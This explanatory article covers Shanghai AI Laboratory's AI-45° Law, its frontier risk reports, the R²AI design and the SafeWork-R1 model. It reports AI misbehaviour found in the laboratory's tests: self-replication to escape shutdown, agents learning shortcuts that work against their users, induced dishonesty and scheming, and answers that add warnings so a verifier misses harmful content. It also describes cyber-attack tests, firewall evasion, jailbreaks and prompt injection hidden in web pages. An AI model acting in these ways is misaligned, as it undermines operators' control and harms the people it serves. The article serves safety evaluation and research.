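# The AI-45° Law at Shanghai AI Laboratory: strategy, SafeWork-R1 and Lu Chaochao's part

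## What does the AI-45° Law say, and how did it begin?

The AI-45° Law is the principle that AI systems should become safer about as fast as they become more capable. The name comes from a chart with capability on the horizontal axis and safety on the vertical axis, where equal progress on both traces a 45-degree line. Zhou Bowen, the director of Shanghai AI Laboratory, presented the principle in July 2024, and he and three colleagues set it out in a position paper that December. Although it is called a law, it is its proposers' recommendation for how AI should be developed, unlike the scaling laws of machine learning, which summarise measurements of how a model's performance relates to its size and training data.

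Shanghai AI Laboratory is a state-backed research institute, known abroad mainly for its InternLM language models. It also tests other developers' systems, and had tested nearly a hundred by August 2025, according to Xinhua Silk Road's *"AI-45° Law" balances safety, performance for sustainable global AI development* (2025). Zheng (2024) reported in *专家:通专融合是通往通用人工智能的战略路径*, for the news site Huanqiu, that Zhou is the laboratory's director and chief scientist, holds a chair at Tsinghua University and founded a technology company. The laboratory uses "safety" broadly, to cover avoiding harm, alignment with human values and general trustworthiness. Its stated goal is trustworthy AGI, meaning artificial general intelligence (a system with human-level ability across most intellectual work) that people can rely on.

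### The speech of July 2024

Zhou gave the speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC), held each July in Shanghai. According to Concordia AI (2024), a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, Premier Li Qiang made the opening remarks at the 2024 conference, and Shanghai's party secretary announced a Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance. The fullest account of the speech is *让人工智能既“聪明”又可信* ("Making AI both 'smart' and trustworthy"), a report by Gao, Ye and colleagues (2024) published in Shanghai's Xinmin Evening News on 4 July, the day of the speech. It gives the law's Chinese name as 人工智能45°平衡律, which translates as the "AI 45° balance law", though the English name omits "balance".

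Zhou began with the public's worries about AI: leaked data, forged content, bias, lost jobs and, at the extreme, the loss of human control familiar from films. Zhou thought most of these dangers were still potential and shared one cause, the lopsided way AI was developing. The chart illustrated this with technical capability, which was growing exponentially, on the horizontal axis and the safety techniques of the day on the vertical axis. These techniques included red teaming (attacking a system on purpose to find its faults), guardrails and evaluations. Zhou called them fragmented and said developers added them after the fact. The result was AI that limps, which the laboratory later called "crippled" AI in English.

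In his speech, Zhou attributed the imbalance to investment. He said safety research lagged far behind capability research in how systematic the work was, how many skilled people it attracted, how strong the commercial motive was and how much computing power it received. Gao and colleagues report no figures for any of these, so the comparison rests on Zhou's judgement.

Zhou concluded from this diagnosis that safety and performance should advance roughly along the 45° line over the long run. Short-term fluctuation is acceptable, but development should not stay below 45° for long. It should not stay above 45° for long either, since that would hold back progress and industrial use. Zhou did not specify a time limit. The speech also presented a three-stage "Causal Ladder" as one possible technical route to trustworthy AGI. Zhou said most existing work was still at the first stage.

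### The position paper of December 2024

*Towards AI-45° Law* (Yang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) developed the speech into a framework. Lu Chaochao is the second of its four authors and Zhou the last. The paper calls for capability and safety to improve at equal rates, and it treats the 45° line as a guide that allows deviation. It leaves empirical validation to future work.

In the July speech, a developer could err on either side of the line. In the December paper, Yang and colleagues warn against capability that outruns safety, but not against too much safety. *R²AI* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the laboratory with both Lu and Zhou among its authors, again warns that rising above the line "may unnecessarily stall innovation". The laboratory has thus published both a one-sided and a two-sided form of the principle. A developer who spends two years on safety alone does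 nothing wrong under the one-sided form, but may eventually have to stop under the two-sided form.

Yang and colleagues also add two kinds of threshold. A red line marks a capability or behaviour with catastrophic potential, such as an AI system copying itself without human approval. A yellow line is an earlier warning, set so that developers can respond before a system reaches a red line. The laboratory's later risk assessments apply both. Sun and colleagues draw both as trajectories alongside the 45° line, which is awkward because they define the two differently. They define yellow lines by the gap between capability and safety, as the point where "capability begins to outpace safety", but define red lines by the harm itself, which must never occur whatever the balance between the two. A system could keep perfect balance and still acquire a capability that belongs behind a red line, so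 the thresholds cover risks that the 45° rule alone would miss.

The Causal Ladder is named after the "ladder of causation" of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who pioneered the modern study of cause and effect. Pearl sorts questions into three rungs: association, intervention and counterfactuals. Yang and colleagues match these rungs with three layers of safety methods.

The Approximate Alignment Layer corresponds to association, which means inferring one thing from seeing another. A typical method is supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. The model learns a correlation between kinds of request and kinds of approved reply. This works on requests that resemble the examples but is less dependable on others. Sun and colleagues describe this sort of alignment as "static and correlation-based".

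The Intervenable Layer corresponds to Pearl's second question, "What happens if we do something?" In mechanistic interpretability, for example, researchers look for the components of a model that produce an unsafe behaviour, then alter them or switch them off and observe whether the behaviour changes. Gao and colleagues' report of the speech similarly describes this stage as intervening on a system to investigate its causal mechanisms.

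The Reflectable Layer is at the top and is paired with counterfactuals, which concern what would have happened had things been different. At this layer, the AI system itself would use counterfactual reasoning to compare the likely consequences of different actions before taking one, and would hold back if the risk were too great. In 2025, Sun and colleagues divided this layer into three, making a five-step version of the ladder.

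The parallel with Pearl is suggestive but loose. A mathematical result separates Pearl's rungs: observation alone cannot in general answer questions about interventions, and experiments cannot in general answer questions about counterfactuals. Yang and colleagues' layers classify research methods, and no comparable result shows that a higher layer gives a kind of safety that a lower one cannot.

Alongside the ladder, the paper lists five levels of trustworthiness, ordered by what a system does: perception, reasoning, decision-making, autonomy and collaboration. The lowest level requires a system only to interpret its inputs reliably, while the highest requires it to work safely with people and other AI systems.

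### What the angle does and does not fix

"Equal rates of improvement" has more than one meaning, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model scores 60 out of 100 on capability and 30 out of 100 on safety. The table gives its scores after six years under three policies.

| Policy | Capability | Safety | Gap | Direction of travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both gain 5 points a year | 90 | 60 | 30 | 45° |
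| Both grow by 7% a year | 90 | 45 | 45 | 27° |
| Capability gains 5 points a year, safety 10 | 90 | 90 | 0 | 63° |

If safety and capability gain the same number of points, the model's path is at exactly 45° and safety stays as far behind capability as it was at the start. If both grow by the same percentage, the gap widens by half. Of the three policies, only the one in which safety improves twice as fast as capability closes the gap, and its path is at 63°, well above the recommended 45°.

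So it matters whether the law concerns direction or position. If it concerns direction, it preserves the imbalance that Zhou's speech set out to correct, and a long period of catching up would even violate the two-sided version. If it concerns position, the law requires the model to catch up to the diagonal, where safety equals capability, and stay near it. Zhou's complaint about an existing imbalance and Sun and colleagues' warning against "persistent dips below the 45° line" fit the position reading better, while Yang and colleagues' phrase about equal rates fits the direction reading. The position reading makes more sense, but it needs a scale on which a given amount of safety equals a given amount of capability.

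Such a scale is hard to find. Suppose the same model, which scores 60 on capability and 30 on safety, had its capability test marked out of 50 instead of 100. Its capability score would become 30, and the model would move from far below the diagonal onto it without having changed. If both original scores then rose by 10 points, the new chart would show a gain of 5 on capability and 10 on safety, so the 45° path would become a 63° path. A logarithmic axis, on which each doubling takes one step, would change the picture again. Capability that doubles every year rises faster and faster on an ordinary axis but evenly on a logarithmic one, so Zhou's exponential curve would appear as steady progress.

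The laboratory could defend the law as a guide rather than a formula. Yang and colleagues allow departures from the line, and the speech asked only for rough balance over the long term. That is a fair answer to the complaint that no developer could hold a course of exactly 45°. It also leaves the law some use as a slogan about priorities, since nobody needs a chart to argue that safety research deserves more money and people. The defence is weaker on measurement, because tolerating short deviations requires a way to detect them. Without an agreed scale, two observers can disagree about which side of the line the same model is on.

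### Plotting real models

The laboratory has since tried to quantify the two axes. *Position*, a set of slides by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), includes a chart headed "Crippled AI". Its axes show capability and safety scores from 0.5 to 0.9, with a 45° line between them. The older conceptual diagram beside it places systems such as GPT-3 and Claude 3.5 in the plane without scores. The 2025 paper had already used data from the same source to argue that leading models, including GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5, scored much higher on capability than on safety.

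The scores come from AIBench, a ranking platform that *Large multimodal models evaluation* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes as covering intelligence, safety and cost. AIBench is close to the laboratory. Its paper has "the 45° law" in the title and laboratory researchers among its lead authors. The scores may still be accurate, but the platform was not built as a neutral test of whether the law's diagnosis is correct.

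Putting both scores on a scale from 0 to 1 removes the crudest form of the rescaling problem, but the scores still depend on how hard the questions are. A model that gets 80% on one capability test might get 40% on a harder one. The same holds for safety, so a point below the diagonal may reflect a hard safety test as much as an unsafe model. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity* applies the vocabulary of measurement to AI. In that vocabulary, safety is a "construct", a property that has to be inferred from test results, so equal scores on a capability test and a safety test do not show that a model is as safe as it is capable.

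*SDEval* (2025), which uses the 45° law to plot models that handle both text and images, shows how much the choice of test matters. The study rewrote the questions in existing safety tests, for example by replacing words or turning text into pictures, so that models could not rely on remembered answers. On one test, MLLMGuard, Claude 4 Sonnet had the highest share of fully safe and responsible answers (52%), followed by Gemini 2.5 Pro (43%), o3 (30%) and GPT-4o (25%). On another, VLSBench, o3 (55%) and GPT-4o (53%) ranked above Claude (44%) and Gemini (30%). The order changed partly because the models have different ways of being safe. VLSBench counts both refusals and warnings as safe, and o3 and GPT-4o mostly refused where Claude and Gemini more often warned. *SDEval* combined its safety results by weighting each test by its number of questions, so a model's height on the final chart depends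 partly on the size of the datasets.

Rewording the tests also changed where models fell on the chart. GPT-4o's share of fully safe answers on MLLMGuard dropped from 40% to 24%, while similar changes to MMBench, a general capability test, lowered its score by less than 2 points. This supports the laboratory's view that safety is more fragile than capability, at least on these tests. It also means that a single dot per model hides this variation. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) makes the same complaint about safety results in general when evaluators report only an average from one set of test conditions.

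The chart also assumes that its two axes measure different things. *Safetywashing* (2024) tested this across dozens of chat models and safety benchmarks, and found that many of the benchmarks correlated highly with general capability. If a developer used such benchmarks for the vertical axis, safety scores would rise as the model became more capable, whether or not anyone had worked on safety. The points could then stay close to the recommended diagonal even if the amount of effort put into safety, which Zhou's speech had complained about, did not change.

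## How did the laboratory carry the law into its strategy?

In the two years after the July 2024 speech, Zhou promoted the law's message in China and abroad. The laboratory cited the law as the basis for its risk assessments and for a proposed design for safe AI systems.

### From Venice to the 2026 essay

In September 2024, Zhou spoke at the International Dialogue on AI Safety in Venice about the laboratory's technical work on safe and trustworthy AI. In August 2025, Xinhua Silk Road, part of China's state news agency, reported that the talk had attracted wide attention from researchers and companies, and that the law and the idea of inherently safe AI had helped consolidate an international consensus. The article names no foreign scientist or company that had adopted the law, and the one outside expert it quotes works at a university in Shanghai.

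Xinhua also reported that the laboratory had evaluated nearly a hundred models, given safety training to over 200 companies in Shanghai, and led the creation of a medical AI testing centre that worked with more than 30 of the city's major hospitals. These figures measure the laboratory's activity, but not whether the models or companies became safer.

At the main forum of WAIC on 26 July 2025, Zhou called for research into 内生安全, "endogenous" or built-in safety. *WAIC2025：AI加速重构产业生态* (Song and Chen, 2025) compares this to the human immune system, explaining that a system should have its own defences instead of relying on outside protection such as a firewall. Zhou also argued that the safety of each depends on the safety of all, and called for a global governance framework.

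The laboratory's English slogan for built-in safety is "Make Safe AI". Sun and colleagues contrast it with "Make AI Safe", the usual practice of building a model and then adding protections. They consider that practice brittle, expensive and always late to respond to new attacks. AI45Lab, a research group within the laboratory, is named after the law. It says its mission is to make safety and capability "co-evolve", with "Make Safe AI" as its core technical vision.

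In 2026 Zhou wrote an essay for the official magazine of the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator. Trivium China's *Policy advisor criticizes AI safety practices* (2026) reports that Zhou objected, as in the 2024 speech, to companies building models first and adding guardrails later. In July 2026 Zhou spoke at a WAIC forum on the safety of frontier models and AI agents. The forum's organiser, Concordia AI, lists the themes in its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, as open-weight models, global governance and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors.

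Those accounts do not show whether Zhou named the law in the essay or at the forum, but he had not abandoned the name. An entry dated 26 August 2026 on his Tsinghua University page still describes the laboratory's first risk report, listed under Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025), as guided by the "AI-45° Law". In the laboratory's research papers, the law had become more of a background assumption. Sun and colleagues' slides for ICML 2026 show the 45° line, but their abstract refers to safety and capability coevolving without mentioning the law.

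### The risk framework and its results

In July 2025 the laboratory and Concordia AI published the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, also called SafeWork-F1, a method for identifying and limiting severe risks from general-purpose AI. The first risk report, Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), applied the framework to 18 models from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba.

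The framework analyses a risk by its deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. For example, a model's ability to find mistakes in laboratory procedures is useful to honest biologists, but it becomes dangerous if the threat source is a group trying to make a weapon and the deployment environment is a public service that does not check its users. Shanghai AI Lab uses such combinations to set its thresholds. Red lines are unacceptable outcomes, and yellow lines are concrete threat scenarios that could contribute to them.

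Evaluators cannot stage a biological attack to see whether a model would help, so they test for parts of the scenario. In biology, they measured whether models could correct faulty laboratory protocols, what hazardous knowledge the models had and how often they refused to share it. In cyber offence, they used exercises in which a model must break into a server and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The results place models in one of three zones:

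- **Green:** the developer can deploy the model routinely and keep monitoring it.
- **Yellow:** the developer should strengthen protections and control deployment.
- **Red:** the developer should suspend development, deployment or both until it has reduced the risk.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, February 2026) updated five of the seven risk areas. Its list of 13 models included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The table compares the July 2025 zones with the newer findings.

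| Risk area | Zone in July 2025 | Finding in February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Green for all models | Highest score 0.335 out of 1; no model completed a full attack chain |
| Biological and chemical risks | Yellow not ruled out for most models | No update |
| Persuasion and manipulation | Yellow for most models | Models shifted opinions in 82–99% of cases |
| Strategic deception and scheming | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | Making 1–5% of training data misaligned was enough to cause dishonesty in unrelated areas |
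| Uncontrolled AI research and development | Green for all models | Agents learned unsafe shortcuts from their own past work |
| Self-replication | Green for most, yellow for some reasoning models | One older model escaped shutdown by copying itself in 70% of trials |
| Collusion between AI agents | No zone given | No update |

No model was in the red zone in 2025. The February 2026 report has no equivalent finding. Its summary table omits the zones, and its conclusion describes current risks only as "manageable". Readers can compare scores but cannot tell whether any model had moved from green to yellow. This gap is significant because the zone determines what a developer is supposed to do.

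The cyber results show why a clear verdict would help. The main test, PACEbench, has 32 environments, from single vulnerable machines to networks where one break-in opens the way to the next. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, ahead of GPT-5.2 at 0.280. In the hardest chain, Claude and Gemini 3 Pro broke into the first machine but could not move on to the next network.

Three of the environments have a firewall that filters out suspicious traffic. Liu and colleagues write that no model got past a firewall, yet their results table lists one success each for Claude, GPT-5.2 and MiniMax-M2.1 in these environments. The overall scores include these successes. Without them, Claude's score would be about 0.27 and GPT-5.2's about 0.21. The contradiction matters because an early warning should catch a model getting past a working defence.

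AI45Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice (F1.5)*, a summary of the February report, counts any shift in the intended direction as successful persuasion, so its alarming persuasion figures can include very small shifts. Liu and colleagues also trained models to resist persuasion, and cut the average shift in one small model's opinions by 62%. This training protects AI systems from manipulation by other AI systems, but does not make a persuasive model less able to influence people.

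To test self-replication, the researchers ran an agent as a service on a cluster of computers while an automatic process kept shutting down its copies. Claude 3.7 Sonnet set up a separate copy beyond the reach of the shutdowns in 70% of trials, and DeepSeek-V3 did so in 50%. Of the 21 model variants tested, 14 never did. Because the instructions told the agent to keep the service running, the experiment measures whether models can and will copy themselves when a task calls for it, and is weak evidence of any drive to survive. The test used models from the 2025 report, so its results don't cover the newer models.

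The February results also don't describe the models of late 2026. In August 2026, Concordia AI, which runs a separate risk monitor, announced that the monitor's risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold.

### What the law adds to the thresholds

Both risk reports name the law as their guide, but a developer could use the same thresholds without it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, lists twelve developers with published policies for managing severe risks. The first of these policies dates from September 2023, ten months before Zhou's speech. Yang and colleagues acknowledged this earlier work in 2024, when they presented the yellow line as a way to "complement and extend" schemes such as Anthropic's.

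An early-warning level doesn't depend on the law either. Google DeepMind (2025) already used early-warning evaluations in its Frontier Safety Framework, and in April 2026 it added "tracked capability levels" to identify less extreme risks sooner. Concordia AI has also continued this kind of work with another partner, the Chinese developer Z.AI. In November 2026 they published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download and run.

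The law could add a rule about trends. Suppose each new model from a developer is more capable and slightly less safe than the last, but all remain in the green zone. The thresholds require only continued monitoring, but under the 45° principle, the decline itself is a problem. Shanghai AI Lab found a similar pattern in 2025, when safety scores in cyber offence were gradually falling among newer models, although every model was still in the green zone. Its report also gave each model's general capability scores on 12 benchmarks, so the laboratory had the data to compare the two trends.

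However, the 2025 report asked researchers to pay more attention to the decline without saying how large a decline should delay a release or require more spending on safety. Until the laboratory sets such a rule, the law explains why the laboratory cares about the thresholds but changes little about how they work.

A trend rule would also need to treat risks separately. In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving while safety against loss of control had stagnated. A single safety score could rise under those conditions, so a developer could appear to keep to the 45° line while making no progress on one of the most serious dangers.

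### R²AI and the argument by induction

The risk reports assess finished models, mostly from other developers. R²AI (Resistant and Resilient AI) is the laboratory's proposal for a system that would keep improving its own safety while in use. Sun and colleagues published it in September 2025, and it became a position paper at ICML 2026. They define resistance as withstanding known threats, and resilience as recovering from unforeseen ones and adapting to them.

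The design divides the work between two models, following the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, intuitive thinking and slow, deliberate thinking. The fast safe model is a lightweight filter that checks incoming requests and outgoing answers. The slow safe model is a large model that writes the answers, reasons about their consequences, and handles cases too ambiguous for the filter. Developers can update the filter quickly when a new attack appears, while the slow model learns more general lessons over time.

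Both models train in a "safety wind tunnel", named after the tunnels in which engineers test aircraft. An attacker, which could be a language model, tries to provoke unsafe behaviour, and a verifier judges whether it has succeeded. The two safe models learn from the verdicts, and the attacker becomes more sophisticated as they improve. Attacks found in real use are added to the training so it keeps up with actual threats.

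"Make Safe AI" differs less from ordinary practice than one would expect from the slogan. The fast model is a guardrail and the attacker does red teaming, both of which Sun and colleagues class under "Make AI Safe". The new parts of their proposal are the continuous loop that connects the two and the aim of building safety into the slow model's own reasoning.

More controversially, Sun and colleagues would let the system form goals under continual supervision, arguing that safe goals can keep its behaviour consistent in new situations. Some researchers instead favour "Tool AI", which avoids giving systems their own goals, because having them makes a capable system that can act in the world more dangerous. Sun and colleagues accept that the goals could drift. This makes the system's updates harder to keep safe, since each one might change its goals as well as its performance.

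Sun and colleagues argue that the system can nevertheless remain safe indefinitely. They use mathematical induction, which proves a statement for every step in a sequence by proving it for the first step and showing that each step carries it to the next. Let *Aₜ* be the system at step *t*, and let *M* be the set of systems that meet agreed safety conditions. The argument has three steps:

1. At some time *t₀*, developers can build a system that is verifiably safe, so *Aₜ₀* is in *M*.
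2. There is an update process that preserves safety: whenever *Aₜ* is in *M*, the updated system *Aₜ₊₁* is in *M* too.
3. Therefore the system is in *M* at every step from *t₀* onwards.

The reasoning is valid, but the second step assumes most of what needs proving, because nobody has shown how to build an update process that never makes a safe system unsafe. The first step is also hard, because verifying that a system is safe is harder than testing it for known dangers. In July 2025 the laboratory could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in the yellow zone for biological and chemical risks.

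A small chance of failure at each update is enough to break the guarantee. If each update independently has a 99% chance of preserving safety, the chance that a hundred updates all do so is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, each update's chance of failure would have to be about 1 in 10,000. These numbers are only an illustration, because one undetected weakness could affect many updates, so real failures may not be independent.

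The laboratory's own experiments also cast doubt on the second step. When Liu and colleagues let agents build memories and tools from past tasks, many learned shortcuts that earned high scores but worked against the interests of the people the agents were meant to serve. Some also reused unsafe tools they had made. Adding safety reminders to the agents' instructions helped in some cases, but substantial risk remained.

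Another of their experiments had a better result. Agents on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, could rewrite the file that defined their character. The researchers gave one rewritten file to four models, then attacked them with instructions hidden in web pages. The attacks succeeded less often against all four, and the success rate against Qwen3-32B fell from 53% to 33%. But 34 of the 100 most popular posts on the site discussed safety, so the agents had been learning from unusually helpful material. The experiments show that learning from experience can make a system either more or less safe. They do not refute the R²AI design, which none of these agents used.

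Sun and colleagues expect some threats to defeat the existing safeguards, so they propose supplementing the induction with "reset and recover". When the system detects red-line behaviour, it halts, revises its safety conditions and rebuilds a verified version from trusted earlier components. The induction then starts again from that version. This is more realistic than an unbroken chain of safe updates, but the guarantee is weaker, because the system is safe only between failures, and only if something detects them.

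If one update in a hundred is unsafe and the verifier catches nine out of ten of these before release, the chance of releasing no unsafe version in a hundred updates rises from 37% to about 90%. If a failure is caught only after release, restoring an earlier version of the system does not undo what the later one did. It cannot recall a pathogen the system helped someone make, or delete copies the system has placed on computers outside its operators' control. Sun and colleagues themselves warn that "a single catastrophic failure could be irreversible". Against such harms, R²AI can be only as safe as its checks before release, and the paper reports no tests of how reliable those checks would be.

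## How was SafeWork-R1 trained, and do its results show safety and capability growing together?

SafeWork-R1 is the laboratory's main evidence that a developer can follow the AI-45° Law in practice, because it is a working model, whereas R²AI is only a design. Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025), the technical report, presents the model as a demonstration of "coevolution", meaning that safety and capability improved together during training. The laboratory started with Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open-weight model from Alibaba that handles text and images, and trained it further with a four-stage method called SafeLadder. Anyone can download the resulting model under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to its model card, *SafeWork-R1*.

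### The four stages of SafeLadder

The first stage taught the model to reason at length before answering. The team collected worked solutions to problems in mathematics and logic, and had more capable "teacher" models write others. If a problem included a picture, the team first described its key contents in words so that a text-only teacher could solve the problem. Programs or a second language model checked solutions to problems with a definite answer, and a scoring model ranked the rest. The team then trained the base model to imitate the solutions that passed.

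The second stage used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to a question, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to write answers like the high-scoring ones. The team trained general capability first, then safety, values and general capability together. It said it chose this order because models tend to forget safety training when they are later trained on harder tasks, and because a more capable model understands complicated prompts better, which helps it avoid unsafe answers. The team also reworded unsafe questions to imitate jailbreaks, prompts designed to get past a model's safety training.

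The learning algorithm, CPGD, uses each answer's "advantage", its reward minus the average reward for answers to the same prompt. An answer that scores 0.9 when the average is 0.6 has an advantage of 0.3, so the algorithm makes the model more likely to produce it. To keep training stable, CPGD limits how far a single answer can push the model in one update and penalises the model for drifting too far from its previous version.

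The third stage rewarded shorter reasoning. Reasoning models often produce unsafe material in their reasoning even when the final answer is safe, so the team expected shorter reasoning to reduce the risk. For each general question, the team sorted the model's answers by length, then slightly raised the reward for the shorter half and lowered it for the longer half. If every answer earned a reward of 1, the increase and the decrease would each be 0.025.

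The last stage taught the model to search the web and state how confident it was. A model rewarded only for correct answers can become overconfident, so the team set a target of 0.9 for reliability, or how well the model's confidence matched its correctness. Whenever reliability was below target, the algorithm gave it more weight.

On four search tests, average accuracy rose from 26% for the base model to 43% for SafeWork-R1, and the share of answers that were confident but wrong fell from 43% to 8%. GPT-4.1 was more accurate, at 49%, but gave confident wrong answers 46% of the time. However, SafeWork-R1 also marked more correct answers as uncertain than the base model did. Its reliability was 75%, so confidence and correctness disagreed in 25% of answers. Since 8% were confident and wrong, about 17% must have been correct but marked uncertain, compared with about 1% for the base model.

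### Verifiers and rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers. For mathematics, a program can compare the answer with the known solution, but there is no simple rule for judging whether advice is safe. The team therefore trained three verifiers, which are models that score another model's answers.

The safety verifier is a small Qwen model trained on about 45,000 examples that combine text and images, along with other data. Human annotators sorted answers into six categories, including unsafe answers, safe refusals, safe answers with a warning, and unnecessary refusals. Without a category for unnecessary refusals, a model could earn a perfect safety score by refusing everything. On the team's own test set, the verifier was right 86% of the time, against 78% for GPT-4.1.

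The value verifier judges whether an answer fits accepted standards in more than 70 kinds of situation, such as patient privacy and insider trading. The knowledge verifier scores answers to science and other academic questions and penalises lucky guesses. To train it, the team treated a correct answer as a bad example if the model that wrote it gave inconsistent answers when asked the same question repeatedly.

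In the second stage, the total reward was a weighted sum of four parts:

*R* = *w*₁*R*(visual focus) + *w*₂*R*(helpful) + *w*₃*R*(format) + *w*₄*R*(task-aware)

The visual-focus reward encourages the model to use the relevant parts of an image. The helpful reward favours useful answers to harmless prompts and cautious answers to risky ones. The format reward requires the model to set out its reasoning before its answer. The task-aware reward penalises harm and favours sound values, accurate facts and following instructions. A weighted sum lets a high score on one part offset a low score on another, so how strongly training discourages harm depends on the weights. Shanghai AI Lab says only that it kept them on comparable scales.

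### Gains and losses

The table compares the base model with SafeWork-R1 on the main tests. The first six measure safety and values, and the rest measure general capability. The M³oralBench figure is the average of its three tasks.

| Test | What it measures | Base model | SafeWork-R1 | Change in points | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MM-SafetyBench | Harmful requests with images | 70.4 | 92.0 | +21.6 | +31% |
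| MSSBench | Whether a request is safe in the situation shown | 53.8 | 74.8 | +21.0 | +39% |
| XSTest-Safe | Answering harmless questions that sound dangerous | 91.2 | 99.2 | +8.0 | +9% |
| SIUO | Danger that arises only from text and image together | 38.2 | 90.5 | +52.3 | +137% |
| FLAMES | Values under hostile prompts in Chinese | 39.1 | 65.3 | +26.2 | +67% |
| M³oralBench | Moral reasoning about images | 60.7 | 64.5 | +3.8 | +6% |
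| MMMU | University subjects with images | 67.2 | 70.9 | +3.7 | +6% |
| MathVista | Mathematics with images | 74.8 | 76.1 | +1.3 | +2% |
| OlympiadBench | Competition problems | 40.4 | 59.9 | +19.5 | +48% |
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science | 50.5 | 59.6 | +9.1 | +18% |
| GAOKAO-MM | Chinese university entrance exams | 73.1 | 78.2 | +5.1 | +7% |
| IF-Eval | Following exact instructions | 86.3 | 74.9 | −11.4 | −13% |

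The laboratory's safety average, which covers the first four tests, rose from 63.4 to 89.2. GPT-4.1 scored 84.1 and Claude Opus 4 scored 75.3. The average on the five general tests other than IF-Eval rose from 61.2 to 68.9, which put SafeWork-R1 ahead of GPT-4.1 (64.6) but behind Claude Opus 4 (72.6). These comparisons date from July 2025, and newer models have since superseded GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.

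The report's abstract gives a safety gain of 46.54%, and its introduction gives a general capability gain of 13.45%. Both figures are relative changes, not percentage points. Scores rose by more than 27 points on only one of the six safety and value tests, so the average score cannot have risen by 46 points. The relative changes average about 48%, close to the laboratory's figure, and SIUO's 137% rise accounts for nearly half of that average.

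The general figure of 13.45 covers seven tests, but the report gives no score for one of them, MM-IFEval. If 13.45 is an average gain in points, the MM-IFEval score must have risen by about 67 points. A rise of about 27%, which is more plausible, would be enough if 13.45 is an average relative gain.

The largest loss was on IF-Eval, which checks whether a model obeys precise instructions such as a word limit. The score fell 11.4 points, from 86.3 to 74.9. That is more than the average gain on the five general tests, and more than the gain on any of them except OlympiadBench, but Shanghai AI Lab describes it as "no significant drop". The team mentions the result in the text but leaves it out of the main capability table and that table's average. The loss also matters for safety, because developers often use written instructions to set a model's limits.

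The other loss was on one of M³oralBench's three tasks, where the score fell from 75.7 to 70.9. The other two tasks improved.

The laboratory also applied parts of SafeLadder to other models. The version based on DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, a text-only model, gave harmful answers to 0.2% of prompts on the StrongReject test, down from 62.0%. Its score on FLAMES rose from 31.6 to 72.2. Its score on AIME 2024, a competition mathematics test, rose from 67.1 to 74.2, but its scores on GPQA Diamond and another mathematics test each fell by about a point. More than one base model therefore showed large safety gains and smaller, less even capability gains.

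### How good is the safety evidence?

The team also attacked the model with about 30 fixed jailbreak methods, some automated attacks, and longer conversations that led up to a harmful request. In those conversations, SafeWork-R1 gave harmless responses 90% of the time, compared with 81% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 63% for GPT-4o and 61% for the base model.

The laboratory's own safety verifier scored the answers in these tests, and it had also supplied rewards during training. If the verifier wrongly approves some kinds of harmful answers, training will encourage the model to write more of them, and the tests will count them as safe. The comparison also favours SafeWork-R1 because the rival models were not trained against this verifier.

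Shanghai AI Lab found signs of this problem when it read some of the conversations. SafeWork-R1 tended to add more warnings than other models, and the verifier did not give high harm scores to some of its answers with harmful content. A model that has learned to attach a warning to a dangerous answer could look safer than it is. The team doesn't report how often this happened, so readers can't correct the 90% figure for it.

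This objection applies to some of the safety results more than others. GPT-4o judged the answers on XSTest-Safe, and a separate scoring model judged those on FLAMES, although some of the people who created FLAMES also worked on SafeWork-R1. The report names no judge for the other three safety tests. The team also chose the risk categories in the verifier's training data to be consistent with the evaluation benchmarks, so some of the gain may come from training on the kinds of risk the benchmarks test.

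The laboratory says the model has "safety aha moments", which it describes as spontaneous insights. In one example, a user asks how to improve balance while snowboarding and includes a photograph of someone doing a trick in a city. The model gives the advice, then warns that snowboarding there is risky and that the user should check that it is legal. The answer is sensible, but "spontaneous" is a strong word for it, because the first stage of training explicitly taught the model to reflect on its reasoning, and the safety verifier's categories include safe answers with a warning.

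To look for these moments inside a model, the researchers measured the mutual information between its internal state at each word and a safe reference answer, meaning how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. They found sharp peaks at words such as "remember", "avoid" and "legal". The peaks show an association between the model's internal state and safe answers, but this might arise simply because safe answers share a vocabulary. To test whether the peaks make the model safer, researchers would have to suppress the internal activity behind them and see if the model's answers became more harmful. The report describes no such experiment, which would move from association to intervention on the laboratory's own Causal Ladder.

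The human study has similar limits. The team recruited 243 people to talk with SafeWork-R1 and four other models in random order, and 237 gave usable data. Each participant chose a topic from a set of safety or moral cases and exchanged at least five turns with each model before answering a questionnaire. Randomizing the order was a good precaution because people may judge a model differently after using another one. The team reports that SafeWork-R1 was comparable to leading models and better in some respects, but the written results include no average ratings or margins of error.

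The team also treats the lack of a significant difference between SafeWork-R1 and leading models as proof that they reason equally well, but a study can miss a real difference if it has too few participants or uses an imprecise measure. The claim that SafeWork-R1 "never" deceives users is too broad, since the study covered only short conversations on topics from SIUO and M³oralBench, two of the benchmarks in the main evaluation. The study does provide evidence that people found the model pleasant and careful to talk to, which the benchmarks alone could not show.

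### The path on the 45° chart

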